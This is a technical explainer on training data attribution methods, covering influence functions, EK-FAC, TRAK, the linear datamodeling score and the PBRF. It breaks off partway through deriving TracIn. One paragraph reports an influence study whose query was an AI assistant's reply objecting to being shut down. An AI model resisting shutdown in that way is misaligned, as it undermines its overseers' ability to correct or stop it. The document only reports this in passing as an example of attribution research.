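# Tracing training data's influence along the training path: TracIn, unrolled SGD and final-parameter methods, and what each costs

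## What data attribution asks and how its answers are tested

Data attribution estimates how each training example affected a measured output of a machine-learning model. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a cat. A data attribution method gives every picture in the training set a score, and the pictures with the largest scores are those that did most to cause the mistake or counteract it. Engineers use these scores to find wrong labels and planted data, to choose training data, and to explain single predictions. The subject began in statistics, well before neural networks were common. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to work in the 1960s and 1970s on how far one outlier can pull a fitted line away from the rest of the data.

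A score means little unless you know what it predicts, and the scores in different papers do not all predict the same thing. Understanding how training works makes the differences easier to see.

### Training and its notation

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still used for experiments in this field, has 124 million parameters. The training set has $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and the loss $\ell(z; \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$ when its parameters are $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla \ell(z; \theta)$ has one entry for each parameter, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on $z$.

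Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes many such moves, each based on a few examples. At step $t$ it draws a minibatch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of $B$ examples, averages their gradients and updates the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}_t} \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the parameters move. With a single parameter and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 3)^2$, the gradient at $\theta = 1$ is $-2$, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 1.2. A run starts from some $\theta_0$, usually random, and ends after $T$ updates at $\theta_T$. It normally passes through the whole training set several times, so each example enters several updates. The sequence of parameter values and minibatches is the training path (many papers call it the trajectory). A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one step, sometimes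 with the optimizer's internal state.

One more object comes up throughout. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, for a minibatch

$$H_t = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}_t} \nabla^2 \ell(z_i; \theta_t),$$

and it describes curvature: how much the gradient itself changes when the parameters move in a given direction. In the one-parameter case above it equals 1 everywhere, so moving $\theta$ by 0.2 changes the gradient by 0.2. Curvature matters for attribution because an example that shifts the parameters early in training also alters every gradient that SGD computes afterwards.

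The output under study is called the query. It is often a single test example, and $\phi(\theta)$ stands for its measured value, most often the loss on that example.

### The counterfactual question

Data attribution asks what $\phi$ would have been had certain training examples been absent. The obvious way to find out for an example $z_i$ is to train again without it and take the difference, a procedure called leave-one-out retraining:

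$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \phi(\theta_T^{\setminus i}) - \phi(\theta_T),$$

where $\theta_T^{\setminus i}$ are the final parameters of the run that lacks $z_i$. If $\phi$ is a loss, a positive value means that the example was helping.

Doing this for every example takes $n + 1$ trainings. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, that is 50,001 runs, and one run per example would not be enough. The starting parameters and the order of the minibatches are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and this variation easily hides the effect of one image among 50,000. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of runs needed to estimate a single effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ grows as $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the error quadruples the number of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a check for GPT-2 small with only 1,024 training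 sequences. Removing 50 of them, one at a time, with 50 random seeds, took 2,550 runs. Removing each of the 1,024 in this way would have taken over 51,000.

Most attribution methods therefore replace the deletion by something that calculus can handle. Give each example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its gradient in every update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}_t} w_i \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t).$$

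With $w_i = 1$ for all examples this is ordinary training. Setting $w_i = 0$ removes $z_i$: its place in the minibatch stays empty and the other examples keep theirs. Values in between correspond to no actual dataset, but they make the final model a smooth function of the weights, at least when training is well behaved, and a smooth function has derivatives. Let $f(w) = \phi(\theta_T(w))$ be the query's value after training with weights $w$, and let the score of $z_i$ be $\tau_i = \partial f / \partial w_i$ at the point where all weights are 1. The first-order prediction for any other choice of data is then

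$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i \,(w_i - 1).$$

Removing a set $R$ of examples should change the query's value by $-\sum_{i \in R} \tau_i$. Sign conventions differ between papers. Here a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the measured value, so $\mathrm{LOO}_i \approx -\tau_i$. Adding scores is attractive because $n$ numbers give a prediction for each of the $2^n$ possible subsets without further training.

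A linear prediction assumes that the effects of removing individual examples add up. If a training set contains two near-identical photographs, removing either one may change almost nothing because the other remains, while removing both may change a great deal. Adding their two small scores would miss this larger effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of a group of related examples generally exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The accuracy of the linear prediction therefore depends on how much data one removes and how similar the removed examples are.

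### Three targets under one name

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes separating the target of an attribution from the approximation used to estimate it as one of the main lessons of recent work. "Influence" can refer to at least three targets, which differ in how they treat chance. Let $\xi$ be all the random choices in a run, and let $f(w, \xi)$ be the query's value that results from weights $w$ and those choices.

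The most common target is the average over fresh training runs, $F(w) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[f(w, \xi)]$. It suits someone deciding which data to leave out before training again. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) consider even this too narrow, because a dataset determines a whole distribution of possible models, not only its mean. In their small regression problem, removing data point 30 moved the average prediction most. Removing point 31 shifted the average only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs, and a score based on the mean would have missed this effect.

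Someone investigating a model already in use wants to know instead how the run that produced it, with the same initialization and batch order, would have turned out on different data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this single-model attribution. The target is $f(w, \xi_0)$, with the random choices $\xi_0$ held fixed.

A still narrower quantity, which goes back to work by Hara and colleagues in 2019, is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. It is the change in the query's loss when an example is left out of a single update, at step $t^*$, and the rest of the run is repeated unchanged. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect as ground truth. It can differ a good deal from the effect of removing the example altogether. In a run with 24 passes through the data, an example normally enters 24 updates, so leaving it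 out of one still leaves it in the other 23. An effect near zero at one step is therefore not evidence that the example was unimportant.

What chance does to the accuracy of a prediction follows from a standard decomposition, which Ilyas and Engstrom apply to this case. For any prediction $\hat f(w)$, the expected squared error over fresh runs is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w,\xi))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - F(w)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(w,\xi) - F(w))^2\big].$$

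The first term on the right is the reducible error, which a better method can shrink. The other term is the variance due to training randomness, which no attribution method can reduce because it does not come from the data. Once the random choices are fixed, that variance is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle. Single-model attribution is still the harder problem, because averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would perfectly predict the average run, but a method that predicts the average perfectly may be wrong about every individual model.

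The variance from random seeds is often large. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on hundreds of random halves of a training set, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, and compared the variance from the seeds with the variance from the choice of data. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the median ratio of seed variance to data variance over queries was 3.43, so the seed typically affected the model's output more than the choice of images did. The ratio was 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a task of matching questions with sentences that answer them, and 0.39 for GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text. Both language models started from fixed pretrained parameters and the image classifier from random ones, which probably explains much of the gap.

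### The linear datamodeling score

Because single removals are so noisy, most recent papers test their methods by removing many examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The experimenter draws $M$ random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and trains a model on each, or several models with different seeds if the target is the average run. For each subset, the experimenter records the query's actual value and predicts it by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the actual and predicted values. A score of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely, and 0 is what chance would give. The published figure is normally an average over many queries.

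Suppose four training examples have scores $\tau_1 = 0.30$, $\tau_2 = -0.10$, $\tau_3 = 0.05$ and $\tau_4 = -0.20$, and there are four subsets of two examples each.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_2, z_4$ | −0.30 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| $z_3, z_4$ | −0.15 | 2 | 1.42 | 3 |
| $z_1, z_2$ | 0.20 | 3 | 1.35 | 2 |
| $z_1, z_3$ | 0.35 | 4 | 1.90 | 4 |

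The sums are not losses, because they lack the constant part of the first-order prediction, but a constant does not affect ranks. Two subsets have changed places. With $d_j$ for the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$, the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 2}{4 \cdot 15} = 0.8.$$

The LDS does not measure absolute scale, so multiplying all four scores by a thousand leaves it at 0.8 even though the predicted losses are now far off. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted against actual losses, they found that the predictions of two widely used methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were not of the right order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit both on one plot. Errors of scale don't matter for deciding which data to remove first, but they do for predicting whether a removal would raise the loss by 1% or by 50%.

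An error of scale in a single score, however, can sharply lower the LDS. If the method had given $z_2$ a score of 5 instead of −0.10, both subsets that contain it would have moved to the top of the predicted ranking, and the LDS would have fallen from 0.8 to −0.6. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that one badly calibrated outlier can spoil the result for a method whose other scores are sound.

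The LDS also gives little direct information about single examples. A subset of half of CIFAR-10 contains 25,000 images, and many individual errors cancel in a sum of 25,000 scores. A method can therefore rank subsets well and still be unreliable about a single image. The LDS also misses joint effects between examples, because it tests predictions made by summing individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares the LDS with a direct test, in which the method predicts the outcome for a whole subset without splitting it into individual scores. One of its models reached a correlation of 0.738 on the direct test but an LDS of only 0.386 on the same subsets. The model evidently captured information about combinations of data that individual scores could not represent.

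Noise in the retrained models lowers the figure further. Vary and colleagues derive the size of the effect for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and the Spearman version behaves much the same in their experiments. If $\rho$ is the correlation with the true expected outputs, $\lambda$ the ratio of seed variance to data variance, and $R$ the number of trainings for each subset, the correlation that an experimenter will observe is about

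$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

At the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, a flawless method would score about 0.48 with one training per subset and about 0.77 with five. At the QNLI ratio, it would score 0.98 with five. A low LDS on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly due to the test. Using few subsets also biases the score, and Vary and colleagues offer corrections for both problems. With the correction for few subsets, they achieved the same accuracy with 32 subsets as with 96 uncorrected.

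For these reasons, published scores are hard to compare across papers. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, trained on each of 100 subsets between 5 and 100 times, with fresh seeds, to approximate the average run. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed, which removes the noise, and drop only 1% to 20% of the data, which makes the results much easier to predict linearly than when half is missing. Their method's near-perfect scores come from that setting. Deng and colleagues also report Spearman correlations, but these are computed over single examples ranked by trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects, so they are not LDS values.

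Even with the corrections, the test requires training many models. The CIFAR-10 collection of Vary and colleagues contains 12,000, with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets. The amount of training required is the main reason why evidence about attribution comes mostly from small models, and why GPT-2 small is still in use in 2026. Directly testing a method's predictions on the largest current models would require retraining them hundreds of times, which nobody is going to do.

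### Why finding wrong labels is a different test

Some tests require less computation. A common one uses a dataset with known wrong labels, often introduced on purpose. The method ranks the training examples by score, and the experimenter counts how many of the mislabeled ones appear near the top. Other tests use the scores to select training data and measure how good the resulting model is. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) calls such tests application-specific, in contrast to the LDS and leave-one-out correlation, and says they give only a partial picture.

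Finding mislabelled examples is useful in itself, but a method can pass the label test without being able to predict the effect of removing data. Mislabelled examples tend to have high loss, since the rest of the data pulls the model towards the correct label, so a program that scored each training example by its own loss would find many of them. But each example's score would be the same whether the query was a picture of a ship or a frog, so the scores could not predict that removing a set of frog pictures would affect the frog query and not the ship query. Park and colleagues accept tests of this kind as a useful proxy but object that the results may depend too much on the particulars of the task. Bae and colleagues are at least unsure whether progress in counterfactual prediction will carry over to such tasks.

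Judging whether the top-scoring examples look relevant is an even weaker test, because a training photograph can closely resemble a test photograph and still have little effect on the model's prediction for it.

Another test involves retraining, unlike the label test, but unlike the LDS it checks only the top of the ranking, so it doesn't show whether the thousands of smaller scores mean anything. Bae and colleagues took 100 test examples that their model classified correctly, removed the highest-scoring training examples for each, retrained, and checked whether the model now got the example wrong. A method that needs fewer removals to flip a prediction has found more of the data the prediction depended on.

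### Final parameters or the training path

One way to obtain the scores is brute force. Park and colleagues describe an approach called datamodels, which trains models on random subsets of the training data and fits the scores to the results by regression. It predicts well, but accurate scores may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. The methods that avoid this retraining use gradients, and they differ in which part of the finished run they use.

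A final-parameter method uses only $\theta_T$. The best known, the classical influence function, treats $\theta_T$ as the point where the training loss is lowest and calculates how that point would shift if one example counted for slightly less. Methods that follow the training path also use the intermediate parameters, either from every update or from a few checkpoints. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the first family static and the second dynamic.

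The argument for following the training path is that it contains information the final parameters lack. Bae and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on one dataset and then another, as language models commonly do. The classical formula does not account for this order when estimating the influence of a data point from the earlier stage. Applied to both datasets together, it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, which is false if the later stage has made the model forget part of the earlier one. A similar problem arises when training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, as it normally does for neural networks. A path method can account for the learning rate at each step, the optimizer, and when an example appeared, but it needs records of the run. Full differentiation through training uses the parameters at all $T$ steps, whereas the approximation that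 Bae and colleagues propose used only six checkpoints in their experiments.

Whether a method uses the final parameters or the training path does not determine whether it targets one run or an average over runs. Bae and colleagues follow the path to estimate an average over runs, while Ilyas and Engstrom follow it to predict one run exactly. Final-parameter scores come from one trained model, but researchers often average them over several models trained with different seeds, which brings them closer to the average-run target that the LDS usually measures.

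## Influence computed from the final parameters

Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation changes a fitted model. One application from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the idea into deep learning. The influence function replaces the $n$ retrainings of leave-one-out with a formula that needs only one trained model. The final-parameter methods below all compute or approximate that formula.

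### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the parameters $\theta^\star(w)$ that minimize the weighted average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j\,\ell(z_j;\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \nabla \ell(z_j;\theta^\star(w)) = 0.$$

This must remain true when one weight $w_i$ changes slightly, so the minimum has to move. Differentiate the equation with respect to $w_i$ at the point where all weights are 1. The weight has a direct effect, because it multiplies the gradient of $z_i$, and an indirect one, because every gradient in the sum depends on $\theta^\star$. The two must cancel:

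$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^\star) + H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{dw_i} = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss over the whole training set. Solving for the derivative and applying the chain rule to the query's value $\phi$ gives the score

$$\tau_i = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^\star).$$

The training gradient $\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^\star)$ measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. It is large for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers tend to get large scores. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a parameter change. The same pull moves the parameters far in directions where the average loss is flat, but only slightly where it curves steeply, because even a small movement there makes the other examples fit much worse. The query gradient converts the parameter change into a change in $\phi$.

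The middle factor, $H^{-1}$, can reverse the sign of the estimated influence, as an example with two parameters shows. Let the curvature be 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, let the training gradient be $(1, 1)$, and let the gradient of the query's loss be $(1, -0.1)$. The plain product of the two gradients is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, so the training example appears to help the query. But $H^{-1}$ turns the training gradient into $(0.1, 10)$, and the product becomes $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. The training example is in fact harmful, because it moves the parameters mostly in the flat direction, where the two gradients have opposite signs.

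Koh and Liang found the same effect in a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, but including it showed that many of those images were harmful.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The loss must have a single minimum, so that $\theta^\star(w)$ is well defined, with positive curvature in every direction, so that $H$ is invertible. Training must have reached that minimum, and the final parameters must depend on $w$ alone. The formula contains no learning rate, optimizer or step number, so an example that SGD used only in the first minibatch gets the same score as an identical example used only in the last.

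Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions. Koh and Liang trained such a model on 55,000 handwritten digits, chose a test image it misclassified, and retrained after removing, in turn, each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps, and the correlation over the 100 most influential images was still 0.86. But after each removal they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, so this result is weak evidence about retraining from a random start.

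Large networks don't meet the conditions, because they have many minima and training usually stops before reaching one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian is then singular or indefinite and the formula is undefined, so in practice researchers modify the Hessian before inverting it.

### Damping and iterative solvers

The usual replacement is the Gauss-Newton matrix

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j J_j^\top C_j J_j,$$

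where $J_j$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on $z_j$ with respect to the parameters, and $C_j$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. It treats the network as linear near its final parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss itself. For the standard losses $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, though it may have zeros. Adding a constant $\lambda > 0$ to every eigenvalue, known as damping, makes it invertible:

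$$\tau_i = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_T).$$

Damping also changes the result. In the two-parameter example, $\lambda = 0.1$ moves the product from −0.9 to −0.4, $\lambda = 1$ makes it exactly zero, and any larger value gives it the wrong sign. This happens because the added constant barely changes the weight of the steep direction but removes most of the weight of the flat one. Researchers long set $\lambda$ by trial or rule of thumb, until SOURCE, the 2024 checkpoint method by Bae, Lin and colleagues, connected it with the length of training.

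Even when the Hessian is invertible, it is far too large to invert directly. For GPT-2 small it would have $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries, about 60 petabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid forming it by first computing $s = H^{-1}\nabla\phi$ for the query. The score of each training example is then a single dot product between $s$ and that example's gradient. Finding $s$ requires only Hessian-vector products, and each one takes about as long on a minibatch as computing a gradient on that minibatch.

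One way to find $s$ is the conjugate gradient method, which passes through all the data at every step. Koh and Liang found a stochastic method called LiSSA faster. In the damped form, it starts from $r_0 = v$, the vector to be multiplied by the inverse, and repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

with a new minibatch estimate $\tilde G$ each time and a small step size $\alpha$. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}v$. This is the matrix version of the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, and it converges slowly in flat directions. In the two-parameter example, with no damping and $\alpha = 0.05$, ten terms of the series give the steep direction to within 0.1% but only 5% of the movement in the flat direction, and the product has the wrong sign. After 200 terms it is −0.53, still well short of −0.9. *Better Training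 Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* derives the general rule: stopping after $J$ terms acts roughly like extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. Accurate results can take thousands of steps, and every new query needs its own run.

### EK-FAC: factorizing the curvature

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced the iterative solver with an approximation of $G$ that is easy to invert. Take one layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. For a single input, the gradient of its weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output. The layer's block of $G$ is therefore the average of $(aa^\top) \otimes (gg^\top)$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. (The gradients $g$ come from labels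 sampled from the model's own predictions, not the true ones.) An older technique from optimization, K-FAC, replaces the average of the product by the product of the averages,

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top],$$

and ignores the curvature between different layers. With $M = P = 1{,}000$, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries and the two factors together have 2 million. Inverting the factors separately inverts the block.

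EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ but re-estimates the eigenvalues from actual gradients. This corrects part of the error, and damping then just adds a constant to each eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues needed the correction because a language model's gradient sums over many tokens, which K-FAC would have to treat as independent.

### TRAK: projecting the gradients

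TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, shrinks the vectors instead. It first replaces the network by its linear approximation around the final parameters. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the network's output, and logistic regression has a long-established leave-one-out formula. These features have one entry per parameter, so TRAK multiplies all of them by the same random matrix to obtain short vectors $u_i$ of length $k$. Random projections roughly preserve the dot products between vectors. In the form that *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) sets out, the score for a query with projected gradient $u$ is

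$$\tau_i = u^\top (U^\top U)^{-1} u_i\,(1 - p_i),$$

where $U$ stacks the projected gradients of all training examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of $z_i$. The matrix to invert is now only $k$ by $k$. Since the measured value here is the model's raw output for the correct answer, a positive score means that the example supports that answer.

Park and colleagues average the result over a handful of trained models. On CIFAR-10 and QNLI, they matched the accuracy of datamodels 100 to 1,000 times faster and predicted the results of retraining much better than the versions of influence functions they tested. But the projection can hide real effects. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) compares an example's influence on itself, a clear case of real influence, with scores for an unrelated query. Projecting $d$ parameters down to $k$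 dimensions shrinks self-influence by a factor of order $k/d$, while the bound on the unrelated scores falls only with $\sqrt{k/d}$. Keeping 1% of the dimensions could therefore make self-influence a hundred times smaller and the unrelated scores only ten times smaller.

### What each query costs at language-model scale

The methods divide the work differently between what happens once and what every query repeats.

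| Method | Once per trained model | For every query |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | nothing | up to thousands of Hessian-vector products, then a gradient for each training example scanned |
| EK-FAC | fit and decompose the factors of every layer | one query gradient and some matrix products, then a gradient for each training example scanned |
| TRAK | compute, project and store all training gradients; invert a $k \times k$ matrix | one projected gradient and $n$ short dot products |

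EK-FAC makes the inverse quick to approximate, but the gradient of every training example still has to be computed. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars, and a naive implementation would repeat it for every query. Storing the full gradients doesn't help, because reading them from disk is slower than recomputing them.

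Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the computation. The first was to select 10,000 candidate sequences for each query by keyword overlap, using TF-IDF, a standard search score. This takes little compute, but it excludes any sequence that influences the query without sharing its words. The second was query batching. Training gradients don't depend on the query, so one scan can serve many queries if their vectors $s$ all fit in memory. To save memory, they compressed each layer's part of $s$ to a matrix of rank 32, which reduces 100 million numbers to 640,000 for a layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights. The scores hardly changed, and hundreds of queries could share a scan.

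In this way they reached models of 52 billion parameters, while the largest models in earlier applications were image models of 300 million. A separate implementation in *Usable XAI* (2024) used EK-FAC on models of up to 13 billion. The scans for the 52-billion-parameter models covered at least 10 million sequences, only a fraction of the corpus, and the scores included only the multilayer perceptron layers, leaving out the attention layers through which a model relates tokens to one another. On a toy model of about 1.6 million parameters, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that leaving out attention lowered its accuracy measure from 0.612 to 0.523. Fitting the factors for that model took 1.2 hours, and the pairwise computation that followed took a few seconds.

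One of the queries was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring sequences only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man dying in the desert. These passages resemble the reply in theme, but that is weak evidence that they influenced it, and nobody retrained the model without them.

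### What the formula estimates when training has not converged

Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against a different target, which came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, started from full retraining without an example and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the computed influence function:

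1. Start from the trained parameters instead of the original initialization. The resulting difference is the warm-start gap, which exists because a network has many minima.
2. Penalize distance from the trained parameters, as damping does. This adds the proximity gap.
3. Replace the training labels by the model's own current predictions, so that the trained parameters count as optimal even if training stopped early. This adds the non-convergence gap. Without this step, much of the measured change would come simply from training for longer.
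4. Replace the network and the loss by their local approximations, which introduces linearization error.
5. Solve for the inverse approximately, which introduces solver error.

The target after the third step is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of $z_i$ it is the minimizer of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(h(\theta, x_j),\, h(\theta_T, x_j)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_T\rVert^2,$$

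where $h(\theta, x_j)$ is the network's output on the input of $z_j$, and $D_j$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new output has moved from the old one. In words, it starts from the finished model and makes it worse on $z_i$ while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

The researchers deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training sets of several kinds of model and measured each component as a change in the network's outputs on the training data. For logistic regression all five were small. For neural networks the first three dominated, and in a small language model the non-convergence gap was the largest. On handwritten digits, influence scores had these correlations with the three targets (Pearson first, then Spearman):

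| Target | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the original start | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Retraining from the trained parameters | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

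Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one usually asked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the PBRF as the way to defend the method. The PBRF fairly describes what the formula computes, but it does not help someone who wants to know what would happen if they removed the data and retrained. Grosse and colleagues state that their validation measures agreement with the PBRF, and they leave open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

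The first row of the table probably makes influence functions look worse than they are, though. It is based on very few tests, each removing a single example, and noise in neural network training can easily hide the effect of one example. Influence functions do better in tests that remove half the data at once.

### How much a better inverse recovers

ASTRA, the algorithm introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, was designed to find out how much accuracy EK-FAC loses by approximating the inverse. It combines EK-FAC with an iterative solver. Starting from the EK-FAC answer, it repeats

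$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha\,(G_{\text{EK}} + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k + \lambda I)\,s_k - \nabla\phi\big],$$

where $G_{\text{EK}}$ is the EK-FAC matrix, $\tilde G_k$ an unbiased estimate of the true Gauss-Newton matrix from a new minibatch, and $\tilde\lambda$ a second damping constant. The bracket is the amount by which $s_k$ still fails to solve the equation. The EK-FAC matrix only rescales the correction so that flat directions no longer lag far behind, which means that errors in it slow the solver down without changing the solution it approaches. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and one step size worked in all the reported convergence tests, whereas the best step size for the plain solver varied a hundredfold. Those steps are an extra cost for each query, but a small one beside a scan of the training set.

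The tests covered small regression problems, image classifiers and a fine-tuned GPT-2, with 100 random halves of the training data for each. With one model, influence functions computed with ASTRA had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over several models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC influence functions. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers, so one would expect it to do worst there. At least in that experiment, much of the apparent failure of influence functions came from computing them badly and relying on one model.

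This seems to contradict the 2022 result that solver error is small. A likely explanation is that the 2022 study measured error by changes in the outputs on the training data. By construction, these outputs barely change in directions of low curvature, so a large error there would barely affect that measure, though it can still matter for a query. In the ASTRA experiments, restricting the solutions to directions of high curvature lowered the LDS substantially, and the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in the flatter directions.

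The gap between 0.6 and a perfect score has several causes, which the experiments do not separate. Noise in the retrained models lowers the score of any method, and removing half the data makes the assumption that effects add up less accurate. Ignoring the training path accounts for some unknown part of the rest. ASTRA's solver also improved SOURCE, which does follow the path, so the gain from ASTRA is not itself evidence about the path. How much the path can matter depends on the run. If SGD trains long enough near a single minimum, the scores from unrolling converge to those of the influence function. This convergence is not guaranteed for a short run, or for one that moves from one dataset to another, even if the inverse is exact.

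## TracIn: summing gradient products along the training path

A simple way to use the training path is to track the query's loss as the model trains and credit each change to the examples in the update that caused it. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) based TracIn on this idea in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. TracIn requires no Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum, so it works even on a half-trained model. It attributes the fall in loss during the actual training run to individual examples, whereas the influence function estimates what would have happened without an example.

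### From loss changes to gradient products

Suppose first that every minibatch contains one example, and let $\phi$ be the query's loss. In the ideal form of TracIn, the score of $z_i$ is the total drop in $\phi$ over the updates that used it:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}_i = \sum_{t:\,\mathcal{B}_t = \{i\}} \big[\phi(\theta_t) - \phi(\theta_{t+1})\big].$$

A positive score means that the example lowered the loss, so the sign is the opposite of $\tau_i$ and the same as $\mathrm{LOO}_i$. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Each update belongs to exactly one example, so the intermediate losses cancel when one adds up all the scores:

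$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}_i = \phi(\theta_0) - \phi(\theta_T).$$

This does not work for ordinary minibatches. A batch of 1,000 examples produces a single change in the loss, and there is no obvious way to divide it among them. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that equal shares would give the same credit to examples that lowered the query's loss and examples that raised it.

A first-order approximation provides a way to divide it. For a small update, the change in $\phi$ is roughly the query gradient times the change in the parameters, and under SGD the change in the parameters is a sum with one term for each example in the batch. Collecting the terms that belong to $z_i$ gives

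$$\text{TracIn}_i = \sum_{t:\, i \in \mathcal{B}_t} \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \nabla\phi(\theta_t)^\top \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t).$$

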